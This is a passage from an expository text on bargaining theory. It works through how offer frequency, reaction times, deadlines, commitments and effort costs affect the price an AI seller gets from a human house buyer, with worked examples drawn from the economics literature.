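With long runs, a party that refuses must expect to refuse many more times before it gets a turn, and each refusal adds to the risk. If the risk per refusal falls to 0.01%, the prices in the last row become £68,002 and £67,984.

The theorem of Britz and colleagues covers only equilibria in which a party proposes the same terms whenever its turn comes. It also assumes that the next proposer depends only on who proposed last. This excludes a strict order of nine offers and then one, although Mao's result gives the same limit for that order. Finally, the theorem assumes that every refusal carries the same risk for everyone, so no party is more impatient than another. If one party is more impatient, the AI's weight in the formula for random draws becomes its proposal share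 divided by its discount rate.

*A noncooperative foundation of the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution* (Kawamori, 2014) allows unequal discount rates but has the first party to refuse an offer make the next one. Each party's limiting weight is then the inverse of its discount rate. Under that rule the AI can't make two offers in a row to a buyer who refuses, so its capacity to produce offers doesn't affect the split.

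It also makes little difference whether the buyer knows in advance whose turn comes next. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014) shows that this knowledge can give the first proposer everything in a legislature that decides by majority, but that result depends on the proposer being able to leave some members out of the deal.

### When a turn lasts for weeks

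*Stochastic Orders of Proposing Players in Bargaining* (Houba, 2005) combines alternating offers, randomly drawn proposers and one-sided offers in a single model. The game has three states: the AI has the turn, the buyer has the turn, or the talks are over. It moves between them with fixed probabilities. Houba treats impatience as an additional risk that the talks end. He then shows that every such game has the same solution as an ordinary alternating-offer game with adjusted discount factors. A party's adjusted factor is the probability that it gets a turn before the talks end if it keeps refusing offers.

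With the fresh draws in the table, after the buyer refuses an offer, she gets the next turn with a probability of 9.9%, and the talks end with a probability of 1%. Otherwise the AI proposes again and she faces the same choice. Her chance of getting a turn before the talks end is therefore 9.9/10.9, or about 91%. So she bargains like someone in Rubinstein's game who faces a 9% loss with every refusal, while the AI faces a loss of only 1.1%. With these losses, Rubinstein's formula gives the AI 90.1%, which corresponds to the £68,020 in the table.

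In most versions of the model, both adjusted factors approach 1 as the interval shrinks, and it no longer matters who has the turn. Houba finds an exception when the turn passes at a fixed rate per week, however many offers its holder makes, because faster offers don't bring the other side's turn any closer.

Suppose the AI keeps the right to propose for nine weeks on average, the buyer then keeps it for one week on average, and both discount at 10% a week. However quickly offers follow each other, the price is £68,165 while the AI has the turn and £66,514 while the buyer has it. The £1,651 gap remains because a buyer who refuses the AI's offer still expects to wait nine weeks for the turn. The equations are the same as those for offers that arrive at random, except that the passing of the turn replaces the arrival of an opportunity to make an offer.

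Houba argues that only this version has a sound basis in probability theory. In the others, the turn would have to jump between the parties within a single instant once the interval between offers reached zero, so he regards their limits as purely mathematical. This is a fair objection to taking the limit literally, but any real exchange, even between machines, leaves some time between offers, and the usual formulas are close to their limits when that time is short. In practice, it matters more whether the turn passes after a number of offers or after a number of days.

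### When only one side can make offers

At the extreme, the buyer can only accept or refuse the AI's offers. Let M be the most she can get in any equilibrium. The AI never needs to offer her more than δ_H M, because she can't get more than M by waiting one interval. So M can't exceed δ_H M, and since δ_H is less than 1, M must be zero. The AI takes the whole surplus and the house sells for £70,000.

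Neither speed nor patience affects this result. An AI that makes one offer a month and badly needs the money still gets £70,000 from a buyer who could wait for years, provided she loses at least something by waiting. The AI also has to know what the house is worth to her, since frequent offers can hurt a seller who doesn't. As Houba points out, the outcome changes gradually as the buyer's share of the offers falls towards zero. A buyer who makes one offer in ten still gets £2,000.

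The proof fails if prices are in whole pence and the AI can make its next offer too soon. The buyer can then credibly refuse an offer that is a penny less than she expects, as in the alternating-offer game, and every division of the surplus is an equilibrium. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this happens if the next offer comes within about two and a half minutes, or within about four hours and twenty minutes if prices are in whole pounds.

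An AI that makes all the offers may therefore do better if it can't make another one soon. If it could commit to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would get all of the surplus except perhaps a penny. The same thresholds apply to the game with runs of k offers, whether k is nine or a thousand.

### Calendar time or processing time?

These results measure the AI's patience in calendar time. Suppose instead that the AI thinks k times as fast as the buyer and loses as much per hour of its own processing as she loses per hour on the clock. Its discount rate in calendar time is then r_A = k r_H. If it also makes k offers for each of hers, its share in the limit is

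k r_H / (k r_H + k r_H) = 1/2.

When δ_A = δ_H^k, the advantage of making more offers cancels exactly, even away from the limit. The AI's opening share is then 1/(1 + δ_A), as in Rubinstein's game between two equally patient parties.

But an AI's offer frequency need not rise in proportion to its thinking speed. An AI that thinks a million times as fast as the buyer but makes only a thousand offers for each of hers would get 1/1001 of the surplus, or £19.98, because its impatience would far outweigh its extra offers.

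An AI that sells a house for its owner has no good reason to discount in this way, since the owner waits for the money in calendar time. It might do so anyway if its developers trained it with a fixed discount for each step of computation rather than for each day. Computing time also costs money, but that cost doesn't grow with the size of the surplus, so a discount rate doesn't describe it correctly.

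### Does the buyer have to answer every offer?

The game with runs of k offers requires the buyer to respond to each one. Suppose instead that nine emails arrive while she is at work, and in the evening she reads only the latest and replies to it. The AI has made one offer and revised it eight times. She makes one counteroffer for each offer she considers, so k is effectively 1, and with equal patience and equal delays the price returns to £60,000. The earlier versions can't help the AI, and if they were still open they could only hurt it, because she could accept the cheapest.

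An AI that sends many offers in a row gets a higher price if the buyer must read them all before writing a counteroffer. With an instant AI and a buyer who needs ten minutes to write an offer and five to read one, the price was £63,333. Now suppose the AI sends nine offers in a row. After refusing the first, the buyer spends forty minutes reading the other eight and ten minutes writing her counteroffer, so her refusal delay is fifty minutes. The AI's refusal delay is still five minutes, so its share rises to 50/55 and the price to £68,182.

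If she is free to leave the other eight offers unread, the price returns to £63,333, so that freedom is worth £4,848 to her. She would leave them unread because the AI's second offer would give her no more than she could get by making her own offer immediately, and reading it would take her five minutes.

The AI benefits from making a thousand offers to her one only if something keeps her from making a counteroffer in the meantime, such as a website that makes her click through every offer first. In an ordinary email exchange, either side can write whenever it likes. Ambrus and Lu note that in Perry and Reny's model, where the parties choose when to speak, being able to make offers more often can even be a disadvantage.

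## Does speed help when each side chooses when to speak, or faces a deadline?

In Perry and Reny's model, time is continuous and each party chooses when to make offers. After making an offer, a party must wait a fixed time before making another, and a party that receives an offer may need some time to react.

If both parties can react almost instantly, every equilibrium of this game has an outcome like Rubinstein's, without delay. The compulsory wait replaces the turn order, because once the AI has named a price, it has to keep quiet for a while, and the buyer can accept, name her own price or let time pass. Smith regards the model as treating continuous time like very fine discrete time, with a very small advantage for whoever makes an offer. Suppose a website lets each party post only one new price an hour, even though the AI could compose a million in that time. If both react at once and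 discount at 10% a week, Rubinstein's formula puts the price within £3 of £60,000.

If reacting takes time, the parties may also settle late, and the possible delay grows without limit as reaction times increase. Since the delay makes both worse off, something must deter each of them from ending it. Several equilibria with different shares can do that, and Perry and Reny's game has them, as Costain (2017), in *Costly Decisions and Sequential Bargaining*, points out. Suppose the parties expect to agree at time T, and whoever speaks earlier triggers the equilibrium that is worst for that party. Let m_A and m_H be their shares in those worst equilibria. With a common discount rate r, both will keep silent only if the surplus at T, discounted to today, covers both shares:

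e^(−rT) ≥ m_A + m_H.

If there is only one equilibrium, m_A and m_H add up to 1, so T must be zero. If each party's worst equilibrium gives it £8,000 of the £20,000, and the discount rate is 10% a week, the parties can go just over two weeks without making an offer.

Perry and Reny treat the reaction time as fixed. In Costain's version, each party chooses how quickly to decide, and faster decisions contain more errors. In his simulations, there is a single equilibrium as long as the possible offers are finely spaced. It resembles the one in Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's 1986 paper, except that agreement takes some time and the parties turn down some offers. These are numerical results rather than a proof, but they suggest that we shouldn't put too much weight on the long silences.

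### Offers that cross

If the buyer needs five minutes to read an offer, she may send her own before she has read the AI's. In the extreme case, both always make offers at the same time. Suppose a website collects a sealed price from each party every morning and completes the sale only if the two match. Both plan to write £66,000 every day, whatever has happened before. If the AI writes £66,500 instead, it delays the sale by a day and still gets £66,000. The buyer can't gain by changing her price either.

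In Rubinstein's game, a fixed plan like this fails because the buyer would rather take a slightly worse offer than wait. With sealed prices she never faces such an offer, so subgame perfection doesn't rule these plans out, and every price from £50,000 to £70,000 is an equilibrium outcome. In *Delay in bargaining games with complete information* (1993), Sákovics also found multiple equilibria in continuous time.

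Two parties who are free to speak at any time do not always end up taking turns. In *Emergence and nonemergence of alternating offers in bilateral bargaining* (2009), each party decides in advance how often to try to speak, and an offer gets through only when the other side is quiet. If the parties can let this frequency depend on who spoke last, they end up alternating, possibly after some random delays. If each must keep one frequency throughout, both try to speak all the time and no offer ever gets through. In that case, an AI that can talk without pause gains nothing from it if the buyer does the same.

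### When making an offer is a concession

Smith and Stacchetti also remove the compulsory wait. Either side may make an offer at any moment, the other must accept or refuse it immediately, and a party that refuses may counter before any time passes. Refusing therefore causes no loss in itself, and the game has infinitely many equilibria. They consider only equilibria in which the parties' behaviour depends solely on what each currently expects to gain, which they call its aspiration.

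Suppose the parties don't agree immediately in such an equilibrium. Nothing changes while both are silent, so a party willing to speak on Tuesday must be just as willing on Monday. This means it must speak at a random time and expect to do as well by speaking as by waiting. Silence wastes value, so an offer that ends it creates a gain. Since the party that speaks does no better than by waiting, the whole gain goes to the party that receives the offer. Each side would therefore prefer the other to speak first, whereas in Rubinstein's game each would prefer to propose.

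The simplest case, in which every offer leads to a deal, can be worked out with the equations for offers that arrive at random. Let V_A and V_H be the two aspirations, λ_A and λ_H the rates at which the parties speak, and S = 1 − V_A − V_H the expected loss from silence. If the buyer speaks, she keeps V_H and the AI gets 1 − V_H, which is S more than it expected. While they wait, each party's loss from discounting must equal its expected gain from the other's next offer:

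r_A V_A = λ_H S

r_H V_H = λ_A S

In Ambrus and Lu's game, the AI's own rate λ_A was in the first equation and the buyer's was in the second. Here the rates are swapped, which also swaps the payoffs. If both sides discount at 10% a week, and the AI speaks nine times a week on average and the buyer once, the AI can expect £1,980 and the buyer £17,822. Under Ambrus and Lu's assumptions, the AI could expect £17,822 and the buyer £1,980.

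In the full model, the recipient sometimes refuses an offer and then expects at least what it turned down. If the same party makes another offer, it must be more generous than the first. An AI that sent nine offers in a row would have to make each one more generous than the last.

But the AI doesn't have to write nine times a week just because it can. Each party chooses how often to speak, and in these equations each one's rate must make the other content to wait. This leads to Smith and Stacchetti's oddest result, that a more impatient party can expect a larger share. Suppose each side has an aspiration of £9,000, so that S is £2,000. If both discount the future at 10% a week, each must speak at a rate of 0.45 a week. If the AI becomes twice as impatient while the aspirations stay the same, the buyer must speak at a rate of 0.9 a week to keep it waiting. She now speaks first two times out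 of three. The AI gains £11,000 when she speaks first and £9,000 when it does, so the average price rises from £60,000 to £60,333. In Rubinstein's model with frequent offers, the same change would lower the price to £56,667.

The AI gets a larger share but discounts it more heavily, so its payoff in today's money is still £9,000. There is also nothing in the model that keeps the aspirations the same. Smith and Stacchetti pair each equilibrium of the old game with one of the new, and claim only that this comparison casts doubt on the usual conclusion about impatience.

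The reversal depends on having no minimum wait between offers. Smith reports that if parties can react instantly, any fixed wait between offers restores Rubinstein's outcome, and he expects the same of random waits if their average stays above zero. In his own model, as one party's aspiration nears its highest level, the other has to make offers arbitrarily quickly. A buyer who needs ten minutes to write an email can't do that, so strictly speaking, Perry and Reny's model applies to her. However, if the parties disregard that delay, Smith and Stacchetti's account of why people hold back their offers is more natural.

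Smith compares the resulting source of strength to the "silent treatment", but it has a limit. A party can justify never making an offer only if the other side keeps repeating the same offer without pause. If each offer takes even a little effort, this would take far too much effort for the other side, so mutual stonewalling can't last.

### Going out of reach

Silence can also serve as a commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling described union officials who stir up their members over a wage of $2, so that management can see the officials would lose their positions if they settled for less. Miettinen and Perea (2015) quote this example in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* and model such commitments as lasting for one round. Before each offer, each party may bind itself, at a small cost, to reject anything below some share.

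The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, since it names the price anyway. The responder commits to the largest share that leaves the proposer no worse off than if it waited for the next round. The proposer then gets what a responder would get in Rubinstein's game. With weekly rounds and both sides discounting at 10% a week, the house sells for about £59,500 when the AI opens, instead of £60,500. As the rounds get shorter, this difference disappears, along with the ordinary advantage of opening. Commitments that last only until the next message therefore matter little in a fast exchange.

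A buyer who emails a price and boards a long flight has made a more durable commitment. She can't give way, because nobody can reach her. Take the case in which she needs an hour to counter and the AI a second, both discount at 10% a year, and the AI can expect £19,994.45. She signs an offer that her solicitor can complete and disappears for a week. The AI can accept now, or wait a week for its £19,994.45, which is worth £19,956.17 today. So she can ask for £43.83 instead of £5.55. In general, an absence of length L lets her push the AI down to

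e^(−r_A L) · x_A,

where x_A is what the AI will get once she is back. To win half the surplus this way she would have to stay away for about seven years, or seven weeks if the AI discounts at 10% a week.

A regular routine helps her far more than a single absence. Suppose she reads her messages only at nine on Monday mornings and sends any counteroffer by ten. When she refuses an offer, the AI can accept her counteroffer an hour later. When the AI refuses hers, it must wait 167 hours for her to read its reply. The AI's share is therefore 1/168, or about £119, however fast it writes. A single week's absence costs the AI about £38, but the routine costs it nearly everything because it must expect to lose another week each time it refuses an offer.

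This works only if her offer stays open while she is away. If it lapses when she leaves, the AI has nothing to accept and both sides lose the week. She also has to leave after making her own offer, because that lengthens the AI's refusal delay, whereas leaving before she answers the AI's offer only lengthens hers.

The buyer must also be out of reach, and the AI must know it. With both sides discounting at 10% a week, a week's absence would let her ask for £1,908 and leave the AI £18,092. But if the AI thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she is secretly checking her phone and will back down at once, refusing is worth £18,282 to it, so it does better to refuse. A buyer who can check her messages will want to, and the AI has reason to suspect that she will.

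The AI can use the same tactic despite its speed, because its owner can set it to open its mailbox only once a week. If both parties keep to comparable routines, their refusal delays are again about equal, and equally patient parties get about equal shares. If both instead leave binding demands that total more than the surplus, there is no sale. Miettinen and Perea contrast their model with earlier work by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which lasting commitments can make such a clash hard to avoid.

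### Who speaks last before a deadline?

Suppose the buyer's mortgage approval expires at five on Friday afternoon, and no sale is possible after that. An offer is useful only if the recipient can read it before the deadline, T. The AI must therefore make its last offer by T − e_H, where e_H is the buyer's reading time, and the buyer must make hers by T − e_A, where e_A is the AI's. If she needs five minutes to read an offer and the AI needs none, the AI's offers are useless after 4:55, but it can accept hers until the last second. The slower reader therefore makes the final offer.

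One second before five, she offers £50,001. The AI can either accept and gain £1 or refuse and gain nothing. If it cares only about money, it accepts, and she gets almost the whole surplus.

She can also refuse everything until then. At a time t before the deadline, waiting for the last second is worth e^(−r_H t) of the surplus to her, so the AI can't get more than 1 − e^(−r_H t), apart from that £1. At 10% a year, this gives:

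| Time until the deadline | Most the AI can gain | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| One day | £5 | £50,005 |
| One month | £166 | £50,166 |
| One year | £1,903 | £51,903 |
| Seven years | £10,068 | £60,068 |

The formula doesn't include the AI's patience, its reply time or the number of its offers. Without a deadline, an AI that countered in a second would have sold the house for £69,994 to a buyer who countered once an hour. That result required both parties to reason back through tens of thousands of exchanges, whereas with a deadline the buyer only has to see that she can wait and name the last price. The deadline result still requires the AI to accept a pound, which human sellers in experiments often refuse to do.

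Her slow writing need not matter, since she can draft her offer in the morning and schedule it for one second before five. But if she has nothing ready and opens an offer from the AI at 4.48, she finishes reading at 4.53, needs ten minutes to write a reply, and misses the deadline. The AI has then made the take-it-or-leave-it offer, and can ask for almost £70,000. Any offer it sends between 4.45 and 4.55 has this effect if she starts to write only after reading it. She should therefore prepare her price early and not open the AI's late messages.

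She has another reason not to open them. The derivation assumes that her counteroffer cancels the AI's offer and that she would need five minutes to read a new one. But if she has already studied a contract at £69,000, the AI can renew it with a single word, which she can read in a second. She then loses most of her advantage in being slow, although a scheduled email could still arrive within that last second.

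The AI's owner can respond by blocking incoming offers to it. At 4.50 he shuts its mailbox for the day and leaves an offer of £69,999 open on a website where the buyer can accept it. Now she is the one who can have £1 or nothing. But she has to know that the mailbox is closed, and reading the notice takes her time too. If she learns too late, she will send her own final offer to the closed mailbox and the sale will fail. She also has to believe that the owner can't reopen the mailbox, because he would certainly want to at 4.59.

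The buyer could make the same move at 4.45, and the AI's owner could act before her at 4.40. Each side wants to be the first to visibly stop receiving offers, but if both do so without noticing the other, nobody buys the house. Speed can help a side block incoming offers first, even if making offers faster doesn't help. An owner who insists on approving every deal himself may do just as well. If his approval takes an hour, the AI can't accept anything the buyer sends after four o'clock, while she can still accept its offers until 4.55.

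In the models so far, the deadline is common knowledge. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan consider software agents that each have a firm deadline the other doesn't know. Either agent can make or accept an offer at any time. An offer to share the surplus reveals that its sender is worried about running out of time, so the recipient does better to wait. Both agents therefore wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent facing it concedes everything. In most cases, discounting and attitudes to risk don't affect the result. If the AI must sell by Friday and the buyer must buy by Thursday, the buyer pays £70,000 on Thursday, and would pay a faster AI the same.

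### When nobody controls the last moment

The buyer's strong position on Friday afternoon depends on being able to make an offer in the final seconds. In *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, Ma and Manove (1993) remove that ability by making every offer arrive after a random delay, with all lengths up to some maximum equally likely. In their equilibrium, both parties wait at first, then make and reject offers, and either agree late or miss the deadline. The expected division is close to even.

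Neither side can take everything, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose messages take anything up to ten minutes to arrive, and the buyer's offer reaches the AI at 4.55. If the AI refuses, its own offer has an even chance of arriving before five. Even if the buyer then had to accept whatever it asked, refusing would be worth at most half the surplus to the AI, so it would accept an offer of half. If her offer had arrived at 4.52, the AI's offer would have had an 80% chance of arriving in time, and she might have had to leave it as much as 80% of the surplus. Sending her offer later weakens the AI's position but makes the offer more likely to miss the deadline.

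This balance requires a delay that affects both sides, such as an overloaded mail server. If the only delay is the time the buyer takes to read, her own offers still arrive instantly, so she can make the last offer.

An uncertain deadline adds another risk to waiting until the last second. In Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016), the parties don't know exactly when time will run out, and each may face an opponent who never gives way. Rational parties imitate such opponents and engage in brinkmanship, holding out even though the deadline may arrive at any moment.

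Ambrus and Lu also put a deadline on their game, in which opportunities to make an offer arrive at random and the other side replies at once. Near a deadline a few hours away we can ignore discounting. With a time s left, each party's expected payoff grows with s at its own offer rate multiplied by the loss S still at stake, and solving the two equations gives

V_A = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_H) · (1 − e^(−(λ_A + λ_H) s)).

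The last factor is the probability that anyone gets to speak before time runs out. If the AI averages nine opportunities an hour and the buyer one, then with half an hour left the AI can expect £17,879 and the buyer £1,987. With six minutes left, these fall to £11,378 and £1,264, and there is a 37% chance of no deal. The AI still expects nine times as much as the buyer, however close the deadline is. Here frequent offers help until the deadline, because the buyer can speak last only by chance.

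Reading time also changes this. Suppose she needs five minutes to read an offer. If she has received no offer from the AI by the time five minutes are left, the AI's expected payoff is zero instead of £10,177. Hers rises only from £1,131 to £1,599, because she will probably not get a chance to speak either, so most of the money the AI loses goes to neither side.

The party that receives the final offer may also be better off not knowing the time. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, studies a responder who doesn't know how many offers have come or how much time remains. He has in mind organisations such as a prosecutor's office, where different lawyers handle the same case at different stages. An AI seller that keeps no record of earlier messages and can't tell the time would be in the same position.

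In the basic model, one party makes all the offers. Each offer is either greedy, keeping three quarters of the surplus for the proposer, or an equal split. If the responder knows the time, she accepts a quarter in the last round, and therefore in every earlier round too. If she doesn't know the time, she may refuse in the last round because she thinks there could be another. This adds two equilibria. In one, the proposer always offers an equal split. In the other, the proposer makes greedy offers until the last round, then sometimes offers an equal split, and the responder accepts each greedy offer with probability two thirds.

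That probability makes the proposer indifferent in the last round, since two thirds of three quarters is one half. For a game of two rounds without discounting, Wittbrodt's conditions imply that the proposer is still greedy in the last round with a probability of three fifths. On a surplus of £20,000, a forgetful AI that only responds can then expect £5,333, compared with £5,000 if it knew the time. The proposer expects £13,333 instead of £15,000, and one negotiation in fifteen ends without a deal. Negotiations fail more often when the responder is more patient.

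If the proposer can offer any split, equilibria with delay still exist when the parties are patient, but they require the proposer's offers to depend on what has happened before. The AI's forgetfulness must also be genuine, because if it secretly knows that it is one second to five on Friday, it will accept the pound.

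## What if every round costs effort as well as time?

If a buyer spends ten minutes on each round of offers and values her time at £18 an hour, each round costs her £3 in effort. At a discount rate of 10% a year, delaying the £20,000 surplus by those ten minutes costs her only about 4p in interest. Each round also costs the AI, say, a tenth of a penny in computation. The £3 and the tenth of a penny are assumptions, but the result below depends only on which is lower.

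*Seller-buyer Bargaining Explained by Fixed Bargaining Costs, Risk Preferences and Value Discovery* (Hwang, 2025) argues that fixed costs describe talks lasting seconds or minutes better than discounting does. Two people who haggle over a painting for ten minutes lose those ten minutes, but the painting is worth as much at the end as at the start. The argument is stronger if the deal takes effect on a fixed date. A home buyer who can't move in before September doesn't get the keys sooner by agreeing a day earlier.

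### Why the party with the lower cost takes everything

Leave out discounting, and suppose that every refusal costs the AI a fixed amount f_A and the buyer f_H, both measured as fractions of the surplus. Let x again be the AI's share when it proposes and y its share when the buyer proposes. The indifference conditions become

y = x − f_A

1 − x = (1 − y) − f_H

The first equation gives x − y = f_A, and the second gives x − y = f_H. Both can hold only if the two costs are equal.

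In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) worked out what happens when the two sides' costs per round differ. The party that opens gets the whole surplus if its cost is lower, but only an amount equal to the other side's cost if its cost is higher. The house therefore sells for £70,000 if the AI opens. If the buyer opens, she gains a tenth of a penny, the AI's cost per round.

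To see why, let m be the smallest share the AI gets in any equilibrium when it proposes. When the buyer proposes, the AI can refuse and get at least m − f_A, so the buyer can keep at most 1 − m + f_A. When the AI proposes, the buyer can therefore get at most 1 − m + f_A − f_H by refusing, and she accepts anything better. This lets the AI secure m + (f_H − f_A), or the whole surplus if that is less. Since f_H is larger than f_A and m is the smallest share the AI gets when it proposes, m must be the whole surplus.

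Under discounting, a party loses less by waiting when its share is smaller, which is why the buyer still gained £5.55 against an AI that replied 3,600 times as fast. Attention costs her £3 a round whether she stands to gain £10,000 or a penny, so holding out never costs her less than that.

The size of the difference doesn't matter. Suppose the AI's owner checks every round himself, which costs him £3.01 each time. If the AI opens, he gains only £3, and the house sells for £50,003. If he works slightly faster and his cost falls to £2.99, the house sells for £70,000.

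If both costs are exactly £3, an AI that makes the first offer can gain anything from £3 to £20,000, depending on what the parties expect. Binmore and colleagues add that some equilibria involve delay when the common cost is at most a third of the surplus, and that this delay may persist even as the interval between offers shrinks.

### Is a difference of two pence enough?

It is hard to believe that 2p could move the price of a house by almost £20,000. The result again depends on how far ahead the parties look. Suppose both expect to split the surplus equally if they still disagree after n exchanges, each with one refusal per side. If we work backwards from that split, each exchange lowers the buyer's gain today by the difference between the two parties' costs. With costs of £3 for the buyer and a tenth of a penny for the AI, they must look about 3,300 exchanges ahead for the AI to take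 her whole £10,000. If the costs differed by a penny, they would have to look a million ahead.

Even 3,300 exchanges would use up about £20,000 worth of the buyer's attention, the entire surplus. A real buyer would leave long before that, but in Rubinstein's game she can stop bargaining only by accepting an offer or making one that the AI accepts.

In Rubinstein's model, the parties divide a surplus, so the price can't exceed £70,000. *The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) shows that if the AI may name a higher price, the unique equilibrium is the highest price the rules allow, even if that is £100,000, because the buyer will pay to end the haggling. She foresees this and would rather not start. If she can walk out after hearing an offer, the price falls to £70,000, and she still gains nothing.

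A small dislike of haggling can have the same effect when the parties also discount. In one of Schweighofer-Kodritsch's examples, the buyer gets a little extra satisfaction from reaching any agreement, and this also loses value with delay. For the buyer who needs an hour to counter an AI that needs a second, the formula gives a price above £70,000 if she can't leave and that satisfaction is worth more than about £5.56 to her.

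### Discounting and effort together

Cramton (1991), in *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, combines the two kinds of cost. If both sides know the valuations and have the same discount factor δ, the conditions are

y = δx − f_A

1 − x = δ(1 − y) − f_H

and solving them gives

x = (1 − δ + f_H − δ f_A) / (1 − δ²).

For a short interval τ, this is close to 1/2 + (f_H − f_A) / (2rτ). Both parties again get a positive share if the difference between their costs per round is smaller than the value the whole surplus loses in one interval. If the difference is larger, the party with the lower cost takes everything, as in Rubinstein's result.

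For the house, with a discount rate of 10% a year and the AI opening, the prices are:

| Time between offers | Price without effort costs | Price if a round costs the buyer £3 and the AI 0.1p |
|---|---|---|
| One month | £60,042 | £60,223 |
| One week | £60,010 | £60,793 |
| One day | £60,001 | £65,476 |
| 13 hours or less | £60,000 | £70,000 |

When each round takes effort, quicker rounds raise the price, because the buyer still spends ten minutes on each round but loses less interest between rounds. This holds only if effort depends on the number of rounds. Cramton's bargaining costs accrue by the hour, like an agent's fee for conducting the talks, so a shorter round costs proportionately less and the price approaches a limit as rounds get shorter.

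The extreme result therefore holds only when the cost advantage is large relative to the interest on the surplus. Ten minutes of attention per round is easily enough when the parties exchange several offers a day, but not when they exchange one a week.

### Buyers who leave at once

If the AI doesn't know how much the buyer values the house, effort costs can end the talks. Perry's *An Example of Price Formation in Bilateral Situations* (1986) studied this case without discounting. As Cramton recounts, the party with the lower cost makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and trade happens immediately or not at all. Holding out can't prove that a buyer's valuation is low, because every buyer loses the same amount by waiting. Under discounting, by contrast, a buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting, so a long silence is evidence that she has little to gain.

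Suppose the AI knows only that the buyer values the house at between £50,000 and £70,000, with every value equally likely. With a large cost advantage, it asks for £60,000. Buyers who value the house at more than that accept, and the rest leave. A buyer who values it at £70,000 gains £10,000, but she would gain nothing if the AI knew her valuation.

When the costs are equal and large relative to discounting, the AI opens at £56,667 in Cramton's equilibrium. Buyers with valuations above £63,333 accept. Those with valuations between £56,667 and £63,333 wait, then propose a price that splits the gain equally. Those below £56,667 leave immediately, because proving that their valuation is low would cost them more than they would gain from buying the house. Delay, effort and abandoned talks together destroy 22.2% of the expected gains, compared with 18.7% when discounting is the only cost.

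Cramton also finds a case where a seller benefits from a higher cost of continuing. A seller who loses a lot by continuing can credibly threaten to leave if the buyer rejects the opening offer, so a seller may benefit from negotiating through an expensive agent. The buyer knows that an AI that can continue for a tenth of a penny has little reason to leave.

### Why read the offer at all?

So far, the buyer has had to spend effort only to continue after a refusal. But reading the AI's first offer also takes attention, which she has to spend before she knows the terms. If she expects a price of £70,000, she is better off leaving the email unopened, and the £20,000 is lost.

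The AI would like to promise her £69,000, which would repay her £3 many times over. However, once she has read the offer, she can't recover her £3. If the AI can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it then does better to ask for £70,000, so she has no reason to believe the promise. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment and the other takes the return.

*Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Anderlini and Felli 1999, published in 2001) builds this problem into alternating offers. Before each round, both parties decide whether to pay a fixed cost, and the round takes place only if both do. There is always an equilibrium in which neither party ever pays, because neither gains by paying alone. If the last possible round is known, this is the only equilibrium outcome. The party responding in the last round would get nothing there, so it doesn't pay and the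 round doesn't take place. The same reasoning then rules out the round before it, and so on back to the first.

With no last round, agreement is possible if each party's cost is no more than its discount factor times what remains of the surplus after both have paid their costs. The house example easily meets this condition. With weekly rounds and a discount rate of 10% a year, the parties can agree on any price from £50,041 to £69,997 when the AI makes the first offer. The upper limit leaves the buyer just enough to cover her £3 cost.

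These agreements are fragile. If the parties expected to agree in the next round whatever had happened before, the AI would offer the buyer just what she could get by refusing. But she could get the same by skipping the round, and save £3. She will turn up only if the parties expect the talks to stall otherwise, which would hurt them both. Anderlini and Felli let the parties forget the history of the talks, so that they can drop such punishments and start afresh. If forgetting is likely enough, they never agree, however small the costs. But this result requires both parties to forget at the same moment, which Anderlini and Felli assume to keep the model tractable. A buyer with the earlier emails in her inbox may well remember the talks even if the AI has no memory of them.

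If the AI offered to pay her £3 to read its offer, she would have to read that proposal too. Anderlini and Felli (1997) make the general point in *Costly Coasian Contracts* that a contract about the costs of contracting usually has costs of its own, which create a new hold-up problem.

A private valuation may not protect her either. In one of Hwang's models, only the seller makes offers, each round takes effort from both sides, and either side can leave before the seller makes an offer. If buyers expect a price of £60,000 and a round takes £3 worth of effort, only those who value the house at £60,003 or more will turn up, so the AI can ask £60,003 without losing any of them. Buyers who foresee this turn up only if they value the house at £60,006 or more, so the AI can raise its price again. The same reasoning repeats until no buyer turns up, and the talks end before the AI makes an offer.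 Hwang restores trade by letting the buyer learn her valuation during the talks, so that the seller risks losing her if the price is too high.

Like Rubinstein's result, this reasoning works for any positive cost, even a penny, and deserves the same suspicion. People open emails from sellers every day. A price in the subject line takes a second to read, and buyers often hope for a better offer than a perfectly calculating seller would make. The argument is more plausible when buyers receive a forty-page contract from an AI that they expect to push for the best terms it can get.

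Buyers can also choose how carefully to read an offer. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention*, Ravid (2020) studies a seller who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer chooses how much attention to give to the good's uncertain quality and to its price, and learning more takes more effort. After ruling out equilibria that don't survive small mistakes, Ravid finds no trade when attention takes a lot of effort, and trade with a positive gain for the buyer when it takes little.

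Repeated offers don't remove this gain. In the earlier model of *Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2015), the seller makes all the offers. As they become frequent and the effort of attention becomes negligible, the buyer gets half of the uncertain part of the surplus. An AI that makes every offer should therefore expect less from a buyer for whom attention takes effort than from the fully attentive one who pays £70,000. Competition also helps with the hold-up problem. In *Competing to Commit* (Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth, 2024), an inattentive consumer trades more often when two firms compete for her than when they collude.

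### When another offer loses the sale

When an AI makes k offers in a row, the buyer faces more effort as well as a longer wait. If she has to answer each offer, at £3 of attention per answer, she spends £3 × k before she can make her own. With this cost included in the equations for runs of offers, she gains nothing once it exceeds roughly the value that the whole surplus loses in one interval between offers.

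With weekly offers and a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is about £38. If the AI makes one offer for each of the buyer's, she gets £9,207. If it makes twelve, she gets about £74, which still covers the £3 it costs her to read the first. If it makes thirteen, she would get nothing, so she doesn't open the first offer. The thirteenth offer would raise the price by £74, but it costs the AI a sale worth £19,926. With daily offers, a second offer is enough to lose the sale.

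The AI would therefore do best to stop at twelve offers, but the buyer decides whether to read them before she knows how many will follow. If she expects thirteen, the AI loses the sale even if it meant to send fewer. It also has to guess what her time is worth. If each round cost her £6 instead of £3, the AI would have to stop at six offers.

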